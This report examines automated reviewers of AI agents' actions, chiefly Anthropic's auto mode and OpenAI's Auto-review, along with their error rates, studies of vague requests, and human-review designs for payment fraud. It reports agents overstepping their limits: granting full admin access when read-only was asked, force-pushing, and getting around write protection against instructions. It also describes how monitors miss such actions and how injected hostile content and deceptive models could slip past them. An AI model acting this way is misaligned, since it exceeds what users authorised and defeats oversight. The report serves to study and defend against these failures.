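In an example from Anthropic, one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected that the role didn't match the request.

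### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation can be wrong. An agent might write that an action "is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a classifier that read this might accept it. The software also removes what the tools returned, such as web pages and emails, because outsiders may have written it to mislead.

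Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also read the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. When it read only the tool calls, it caught the most overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Leaving out tool results also removes information the classifier needs, as the supplier payment shows. Suppose the clerk writes "pay today's invoices" and the agent requests a transfer of 18,400 to the account ending 7731. A classifier built like auto mode's would receive the clerk's request and the transfer, but neither the email nor the old account number. The forged email couldn't influence the classifier, but the classifier also couldn't detect that the account had changed. It would have to block every payment whose account number the clerk hadn't typed, or let the fraudulent one through with the rest.

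Anthropic has dealt with a similar gap in coding. If a command could discard a developer's unsaved changes, Claude Code itself first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. Payment software could likewise compare the account number with the one on file and give the classifier the result without showing it any of the email.

### The error rates from March 2026

When Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, it published results for 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases of overreach.

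| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower check reduced needless blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the filter would have stopped. Anthropic accepted that trade-off to avoid interrupting people.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only overreach that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, and the classifier may do worse on overreach that nobody noticed.

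### Taking a vague request as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the stored history of the code. The action was related to the request, but the user hadn't asked for it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

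Requests like this are common in ordinary work, and the classifier does badly on them. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", each with a fixed list of what the agent was allowed to touch. The classifier approved 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged and 68.1% of the safe ones, so on these tasks its approval was almost no evidence that an action was safe. Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they put permitted and forbidden targets side by side on purpose.

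A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that incomplete requests cause much of the problem. It ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose automated reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80%, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope. But 132 of those 143 actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that this meant only their own files, which no reviewer could have worked out from the record.

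Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating whose files or jobs the agent could change and where, and had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | Out-of-scope actions approved, scope stated | Permitted actions approved, original request | Permitted actions approved, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
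| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 58% | 98% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 71% | 98% |

The sentence reduced both kinds of error at once, which a merely stricter reviewer couldn't do. Using a stronger model didn't have the same effect. With the original requests, a stronger model from the same company approved 82 of Codex's 84 out-of-scope actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the slower check, and the software treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked far more legitimate work.

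These are best-case figures, because the researchers took the added sentences from the test's answer key. A real user would have to think of the restriction beforehand. Some samples are also small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code.

The study is also relevant to whether a reviewer should read tool results. In a version of the check that Yang and colleagues ran with several models, the miss rate went from 58% to 62% when tool results were added to the original requests. When the scope was explicit, adding tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Tool results can show that a file belongs to someone else, but that helps only if the reviewer also knows that other people's files are off limits.

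The clerk's request has the same gap: "Pay today's invoices" doesn't specify which accounts the agent may pay. To stop the forged payment, a reviewer would need both a rule in the request, such as "only to account numbers we have paid before", and the list of past payments.

A clearly stated scope can also prevent the agent from proposing the wrong action. When Yang and colleagues gave the three agents the extra sentence and reran all the tasks, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But a written instruction does not stop every agent. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued real coding sessions with three recent models to see when they overreached. One, Kimi K3, still got around a file's write protection after a written instruction not to, while the other two stopped. It was also about twice as likely as the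 next model to treat a question, such as why some code is slow, as an instruction to change something. A company that switches to a different agent should therefore test its automated reviewer again, because the new agent may overreach in other ways.

### A comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in everyday use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

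Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show that auto mode prevents more than half of serious harm. The article doesn't give the share of all sessions that the safety systems flagged in each mode, which could change the result. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, so the systems may well flag more of them for something minor.

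Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would lead to more serious harm in those sessions however well they reviewed. Or the people who kept it may have been more careful, which would make the comparison unfair to auto mode. Anthropic could settle this by assigning the mode at random and counting harm across all sessions. Until then, the figures are a reason to take auto mode seriously, but they don't measure how much safer it is.

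### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, but it needs approval for anything else, including most network use. With Auto-review, a separate agent decides whether to approve these requests instead of a person. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

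According to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI uses a second agent to review actions because the main agent is trained to finish the user's task and so tends to treat an approval request as another obstacle. The reviewing agent's only job is to decide whether an action should run.

OpenAI illustrates the reduction in interruptions with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions, and OpenAI estimates that Auto-review reduces interruptions by a factor of roughly 200.

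| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions that fixed rules don't settle | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| When it stops the agent | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Ordinary actions approved | 99.6% | 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox |
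| Overreach caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |

The last row doesn't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI's test cases were synthetic, while Anthropic's came from real sessions in which the agent was trying to be helpful. The approval rates alone are also weak evidence, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts without necessarily reading them, so the case for Auto-review depends on the bad actions it refuses.

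The two companies made opposite choices about what evidence the reviewer sees. Auto-review reads tool results and can look things up, though it seldom does. A payment reviewer built this way could open the supplier file and find the account ending 2058. It would also read the forged email, so the criminal's text could influence the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic's design avoids this risk but leaves the reviewer dependent on the facts the software passes on. For payments, facts from the paying company's own records seem the better basis for a decision, since the criminal didn't write them.

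Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Their testers found cases in which it approved commands it should have refused. They also warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company combines Auto-review with other controls on its staff's use of Codex. Fixed rules block some commands and websites outright, even when Auto-review makes a mistake, and logs record what the agent requested and which approvals it got.

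### Is a steady checker better than a tired one?

Supporters of automated review first point to the weaknesses of human review. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that he compares them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. Google, Microsoft and IBM agree, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. The strongest evidence for their view is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

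Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't work but doubts that another model is the right replacement. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) objects that such protections are non-deterministic, so the same action can get a different answer another time. He would rather have a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In August, he noted the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

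Yang and colleagues' results support him on consistency. They gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, along with the original requests, and it approved 13, then 10, then 16. An automated reviewer doesn't get worse as the day goes on, but its answers can still vary. Thousands of companies that use the same model would also share its blind spots, whereas in a team of clerks, one may catch a type of forgery that another misses.

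Both companies sell the agents they are reporting on, and removing approval prompts makes those agents more useful. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, and Hembree says that Amazon's customers can run more agents if nobody has to approve each step. Older research on warnings and rare targets supports what the companies say about human attention, but their commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to outside tests. On vague requests, those tests found much worse results than the companies' own.

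Even a test by another firm needs careful reading. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 scenarios in which material that the agent reads contains hostile instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But without any reviewer, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review cut the rate from 19.03%. The test says more about the agents than about the reviewers, and what it does say about reviewers favours OpenAI's. (OpenAI has updated Auto-review since.)

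Much of the disagreement can be resolved by specifying whom the software replaces. Anthropic says its auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had turned prompts off, and "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. A clerk who clicks through 400 cards a day is close to the first case, and a decent automated reviewer would probably stop more errors of most kinds than that clerk does. A clerk who phones suppliers about changed accounts is the second case, and replacing that call with a model's assessment of the payment would make fraud easier.

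### What the person keeps

People still have to do some of the work that an automated reviewer depends on, most clearly stating their intent. The reviewer mainly checks whether the user authorised the action, and only the user knows what they meant. In Yang and colleagues' study, one sentence from the user helped more than a stronger model did. A person who hands over approvals should therefore spend some of the time saved on writing better instructions, including what the agent must leave alone.

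Those instructions can also get lost. The classifier in auto mode applies a limit such as "wait until I review before deploying", but it reads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if compaction removes the message, as happened with Summer Yue's instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that forbids the action.

Decisions that depend on values also stay with a person, because an approval model that quietly settled them would be making company policy. Suppose a small supplier is short of cash and asks to be paid two weeks early. An automated reviewer can check whether the company's rules allow early payment, but someone at the company should decide whether to help the supplier at some cost to the company's own cash position.

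Brandwine's alternative to approving each step is "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, the log records that it acted on behalf of a named employee, and that employee answers for the result even if they never saw the action. This gives people a reason to be careful about what they let an agent do. But it also resembles the crumple zone Elish described, unless the employee had real control over the agent's permissions and the choice of reviewer. It also would not satisfy those laws that require a person to be involved in the decision itself.

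An automated reviewer can even overrule a person. In Codex, a user can approve an action that Auto-review has refused, but the approval covers only that exact action and one retry. Auto-review then checks the request again and can still refuse it if the company's policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This is sensible protection against a hurried employee, but it means the employee no longer has the final say, so a company should decide who does before it turns the feature on.

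High-stakes actions are the last category. Anthropic advises people to review major changes to live systems themselves and warns in its documentation that auto mode shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. The arithmetic for payments supports this. If a company faced ten bad payments a year of 18,400 each and an automated reviewer missed 17% of them, it would lose about 31,000 a year on average. Phoning to check four changed accounts a day, at ten minutes a call and 40 an hour, would cost about 6,700 over 250 working days.

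A company can use both an automated reviewer and a human one. In auto mode, an ask rule still brings up a prompt regardless of the classifier's decision, and payment software could work the same way. The automated reviewer would handle the 396 daily payments to familiar accounts, and the clerk would review the four to accounts that have changed. The payment software should sort the payments by comparing account numbers, since a classifier without access to the supplier file can't identify those four.

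## How to test approvals and make them more careful

Even if the clerk reviews only the four payments a day that go to changed accounts, the company still needs to know how many forgeries the clerk would stop. The approval log doesn't show this, although a manager could easily think it does.

### Why an approval rate proves little

The table compares hypothetical reviewers who each see 1,000 proposals, 10 of them bad. Two of the reviewers refuse 2% of the good proposals. One of these two catches 13.6% of the bad proposals, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused, and the other catches 90%. The reviewer in the last row catches no bad proposals and refuses slightly more of the good ones than the other two do.

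| Bad proposals caught | Good proposals refused | Good approved | Bad approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 2% | 970.2 | 8.6 | 97.9% |
| 90% | 2% | 970.2 | 1.0 | 97.1% |
| 0% | 2.9% | 961.3 | 10.0 | 97.1% |

The first reviewer approves more than eight times as many bad proposals as the second, but their approval rates differ by less than a percentage point. The reviewer who catches no bad proposals has the same approval rate as the one who catches 90% of them.

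To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which proposals were bad. Real forgeries are too rare to provide enough cases, and the company may not discover that it paid one until the supplier asks for its money. The company therefore has to create its own forgeries for the test.

### Planting test proposals

A planted test proposal is a known bad proposal, harmless if approved, that someone puts in the queue to see whether the reviewer refuses it. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

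In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to test the staff who authorise major decisions prepared by agents, such as large training runs. The companies would give staff deliberately flawed proposals and report how many they overrode. Apollo Research, where the report was written, has already tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex by inserting faults into records of real agents' work. Pistillo and colleagues know of no similar published test of the people who review what AI companies' monitors flag. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

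For the supplier payment, a test would have five steps.

1. **Build a realistic forgery.** Someone outside the accounts team writes an email announcing new bank details, modelled on real fraud attempts. The invoice and purchase order have to match, as they would in a real case. If every test arrives on a Monday or uses a round amount, clerks will learn to recognise tests instead of forgeries.
2. **Make it harmless.** The payment software keeps a hidden list of test proposals and never sends them to the bank. As a second precaution, the "new" account can belong to the company itself, so the money comes back if the block fails. A careful clerk will phone the supplier, so someone should warn the supplier beforehand, or it may think a criminal has taken over its mailbox.
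3. **Insert tests at a known rate.** With four genuine changed accounts a day, one test a week would make up about 5% of what the clerk reviews.
4. **Score the result.** The score needs to include refusals of genuine payments as well as tests caught. The company should also check that refusing the test would have blocked the payment.
5. **Tell the clerk.** Straight after the decision, the software reveals that the proposal was a test and points out the evidence that gave it away.

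Everyone should treat a refused payment as a real fraud attempt until the software reveals that it was a test. Otherwise a clerk might refuse a real forgery, assume it was a test and tell nobody, and the criminal could then try the next supplier.

The company also has to choose where to insert the test. It can test the clerk alone by putting a finished proposal in the clerk's queue, or the whole system by sending a forged email to the agent's mailbox. In the second case, the agent or an automated reviewer might stop the payment before the clerk sees it. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that AI companies test the whole system and count the faults that get past both software and people. A company that ran only this kind of test could score well because its software caught the faults, and never discover that its clerks approve everything.

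### What airports have learned

Airport security has the same problem as the accounts department. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of bags with a real threat well below 1%. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners then find out whether they caught it. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

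Screeners usually catch 80% to 90% of these images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examined how far to trust such scores. Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% on average. When 51 professional screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse.

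Unrealistic images should be easier to catch, so the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on planted images also tend to do well on a separate certification test. About 65% of the images looked unrealistic when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it put the threat inside a bag. A forged email likewise needs a believable invoice and supplier to go with it.

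The tests also need to stay secret. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office (GAO), describes a separate programme in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. Local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) normally ran these tests. When an outside contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom screeners wouldn't recognise. A clerk's own manager would be a poor choice to run the tests, because they might not stay secret and the manager would have an interest in a good score.

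Tests can also stop without anyone noticing. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of US airports reported no results from planted images. Some had switched the feature off because it didn't work with new X-ray machines, and others had older machines that couldn't upload results automatically. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. The agency issued new procedures in October 2016, according to GAO's follow-up. An accounts department should record how many tests each clerk received, because a clerk with no misses may not have been tested.

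### How many tests are enough

A clerk who catches 18 of 20 test forgeries scores 90%, but the clerk's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If the company faces ten forgeries a year of 18,400 each, it would lose about 55,000 a year at a 70% catch rate and 5,500 at 97%. A clerk who stops 80% of forgeries in the long run would still catch at least 18 of 20 in about one round of testing in five.

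The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method.

| Tests caught | Score | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

At one test a week, collecting 20 results takes about five months. If ten clerks share the work, each gets about five tests a year, far too few to rank them. The company can pool the results to judge its process, but a small improvement will be hard to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 tests before the change and 200 after.

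Twenty tests are still enough to expose a serious failure. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of forgeries would catch ten or more in only about one of every 10,000 rounds of twenty tests. These calculations assume the tests are as hard to catch as real forgeries. If they are easier, even 200 tests will give a precise but misleading estimate.

### Consent, workload and what clerks come to expect

Clerks should know that the company plants tests, roughly how often, and what it does with the results, but they don't need to know which proposals are tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers can reuse the data for performance reviews. If a missed test could cost someone a bonus, clerks would have reason to warn each other when one arrives. Knowing about the tests may also make clerks more careful, so their scores could overstate how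 well they would do otherwise.

One test a week adds little work. If each test requires a ten-minute phone call, 50 tests take a clerk a little over eight hours a year, plus the time of whoever writes them.

Tests can also counter the rarity effect by making bad items seem more common, which is one reason airports use them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tried this in the laboratory as a replacement for having two people read each breast scan. The participants, mostly students, searched for a letter in one experiment and a tumour-like blob in the other. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and openly announced test images raised the share to 44%. Each person had half as many ordinary images to read, which made room for the tests.

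People found more of the real targets in both experiments. In the blob experiment, however, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, because people had become readier to report a target without getting better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe concluded that the extra false alarms would be unacceptable in cancer screening and advised against a clinical trial. Wolfe and colleagues tried short bursts of frequent targets, which had the same drawback. But in two later studies of bursts, with readers of cervical smears and newly trained baggage screeners, people also got better at telling targets from non-targets.

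Greater suspicion is more useful in payments than in cancer screening, because a false alarm about a supplier takes only a phone call to resolve. But one test a week probably isn't enough to make clerks more suspicious. To reach a share like the one in the experiment, the company would have to add three tests a day to the four genuine changed accounts, which would mean another half hour of calls. Chen and Howe also report that the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen images. A weekly test is therefore better justified as a measurement than as a way to keep clerks alert.

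### Signals that are easier to collect

Software can record how reviewers behave without planting anything. These signals cost little, but none of them reveals whether the decision was right.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | How a reviewer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | A review too short for anyone to have read the card | A confusing card also takes longer | Leave the card open |
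| Source opened | Whether the clerk could have read the email | The forged email may look genuine | Open it and close it again |
| Edits | That the clerk read the field they changed | Correcting a tax code says nothing about the account number | Make trivial changes |
| Refusals by type | Which kinds of problem the clerk never refuses | Refusals also fall when the agent improves | Refuse some harmless payments |

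Decision time is the easiest measure to overinterpret. A very short time, like the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, is good evidence that no review took place, but a long time is weak evidence that one did. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, people spent longer with the full log than with the ledger but made no better decisions, so a manager who judged the screens by time alone would have chosen the full log.

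Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for changes over time instead of single values. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if a complicated payment takes no longer to review than a simple one, reviewers may be becoming less attentive. They also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The accounts department could do this using the company's phone records, which would show any call the clerk made to a supplier. A call is harder to fake than an approval click, although the clerk could still ask the supplier the wrong question.

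All of these signals become less reliable once they are targets. If the company requires clerks to open the source evidence for every payment, they will open it every time, whether or not they read it. The signals are most useful for deciding what to check next. If a clerk has refused 30 payments this year but none because of a changed account, the next few planted tests should involve changed accounts.

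### Asking for a written reason

If testing shows that clerks miss forgeries, the company could try to make them more careful by having them explain each decision. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with students in a data science course at a US university.

Each student wrote a short plan for a data analysis, and a language model returned eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to write four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. One flawed suggestion cited a made-up theory with fake references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

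The researchers randomly assigned students to three ways of deciding:

- 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion and wrote a brief reason for each decision.
- 65 accepted or rejected each suggestion without giving a reason.
- 66 first chose whether to accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some.

Five students didn't finish. A configuration error also prevented students in the batch group who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so only that group's first choice is usable.

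| | Written reasons | Item by item | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 64 | 65 | 62 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 41% | 65% | Not usable |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 86% | 81% | Not usable |
| Accepted all eight | 15.6% | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| Median time, students who accepted all eight | 123 s | 53 s | Not reported |
| Median time, other students | 297 s | 121 s | Not reported |

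Requiring students to write reasons widened the gap between their acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions from 16 points to 45. Students who had to give reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones, so they had not just become more cautious.

Requiring separate decisions seems to have made little difference by itself. Nearly a third of the students accepted everything, whether they decided item by item or had a single button to accept it all. This is a reason to doubt that separate cards for the forty Friday payments would make the clerk think harder about each one.

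The written reasons were often poor. Students commonly accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "it's reasonable", and some pasted the same phrase under several suggestions. Many rejected the invented theory because it contradicted their argument, without noticing that it didn't exist. Only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Similarly, a clerk who refused a forged payment because the invoice looked untidy would still approve a forgery with a tidy invoice.

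The experiment can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effects of spending more time or getting a hint that some suggestions might be flawed. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than in ordinary use, and students did the activity only once, without being graded. Time spent also isn't a reliable measure of care, since students who wrote reasons but accepted everything took about as long as students who decided selectively without writing any.

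Among students who didn't accept everything, writing reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion. That would add a minute and a half a day for four payments but almost two and a half hours for 400, and at that volume clerks would probably start pasting the same reason each time.

A narrower question might get better answers than a blank box. Tao and colleagues recommend telling people what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. For the supplier payment, the form could include the question "How do you know this account belongs to the supplier?" If a clerk answers "It's in the email," the company at least has an answer it can act on.

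### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down a reason does so after seeing the agent's proposal, which may already have influenced them. Another approach is to have reviewers form their own view first. Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as having the reviewer record a decision before the agent's recommendation appears, or hiding the recommendation until the reviewer asks for it.

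Tao et al. and Mitchell et al. both rely on a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos for evidence that such designs work. In that experiment, people followed the AI's advice more critically when its suggestion was delayed or they had to request it. The study was about AI-assisted decisions in general, not approvals of an agent's actions.

A delay alone may not be enough, since making people answer more slowly was one of the remedies that failed in the visual search experiments. The clerk also needs something useful to do in the extra time.

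The reviewer has to repeat some of the agent's work, which takes time. If a clerk needs five minutes to work out a payment from the invoice and supplier file, doing so for 400 payments a day would take about 33 hours. Doing it only for four changed accounts would take 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. A company that measures its software by user satisfaction could therefore remove the step that helps most, and clerks who resent the step may look for a way around it.

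When a supplier's account has changed, the company can have the clerk check the account number first, by itself. The clerk phones the supplier, asks for its account number and types it in. The software hides the number the agent proposes to pay until the clerk has done this. This is better than reading out the new number and asking whether it is right, because a busy person might just say yes.

### A revised process for the supplier payment

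The table combines these findings with the earlier ones. "Experimental" means an experiment with people supports the step, though none of the experiments involved finance clerks or real payments. "Reasonable" means the support comes from argument or from practice elsewhere.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The payment software holds every payment to a changed account and sends it to a clerk with no stake in the payment. Payments to familiar accounts take another route. | Reasonable |
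| 2. The clerk phones the supplier on the number already on file. | Reasonable |
| 3. The clerk types in the account number the supplier gives, before seeing the agent's. | Experimental for deciding first, in other tasks; reasonable for this version |
| 4. The software shows both numbers, the account previously on file and the original email. | Experimental: people approved fewer unsafe proposals when they had more of the facts |
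| 5. The clerk approves or refuses, and in either case answers "How do you know this account belongs to the supplier?" | Experimental for written reasons, in one study of students; reasonable for this question |
| 6. A refusal blocks the payment and goes to a second person, not back to the agent. The delay doesn't count against the clerk. | Reasonable; the company can test the block directly |
| 7. Someone outside the accounts team plants one test a week and reports the pooled results. | Reasonable as a measurement, with airport practice behind it; experiments support only much more frequent tests as a way to raise detection |

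In the forged case, the clerk sees that the supplier's account has changed and phones the supplier. The finance office reads out its usual account number, ending 2058. The clerk types it in, and the software then shows that the agent's payment would go to the account ending 7731. The clerk refuses the payment, and a colleague warns the supplier and looks for similar emails about other suppliers. If the supplier really has changed banks, it reads out the number ending 7731, the two numbers match, and the supplier gets its money the same day.

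Phoning the supplier is the most important step against this fraud, though this report has no experiment that tests it. The call should help because a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox usually doesn't control its phone. It fails if the criminal has already changed the phone number in the supplier file, so a change to a phone number needs its own check.

A clerk who can find the email in the mailbox could also skip the call and copy the new number from it. The numbers would match, so the payment would look properly checked. Planted tests would expose this habit, because a clerk who copied the number from a forged test email would approve the test payment.

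The daily phone calls cost 6,700 a year in clerks' time, and one test a week adds about 300. Leaving aside the time spent writing tests, the process pays for itself if it stops one more forgery every two and a half years.

The process may work less well after a year than in its first week, once the question in step 5 has become routine. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that can detect this. Some people use the new process throughout, some never use it, and the rest start or stop at staggered dates, so the company can measure habituation by comparing the groups. Randomly assigning each payment to the old or new process would be simpler, but clerks would carry habits from one process to the other, which Wang and Baiocchi show can bias the result.

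With ten clerks and one test a week, such a trial could detect only a large decline. Several companies that use the same payment software could pool their tests, or the software's maker could run the trial across its customers.
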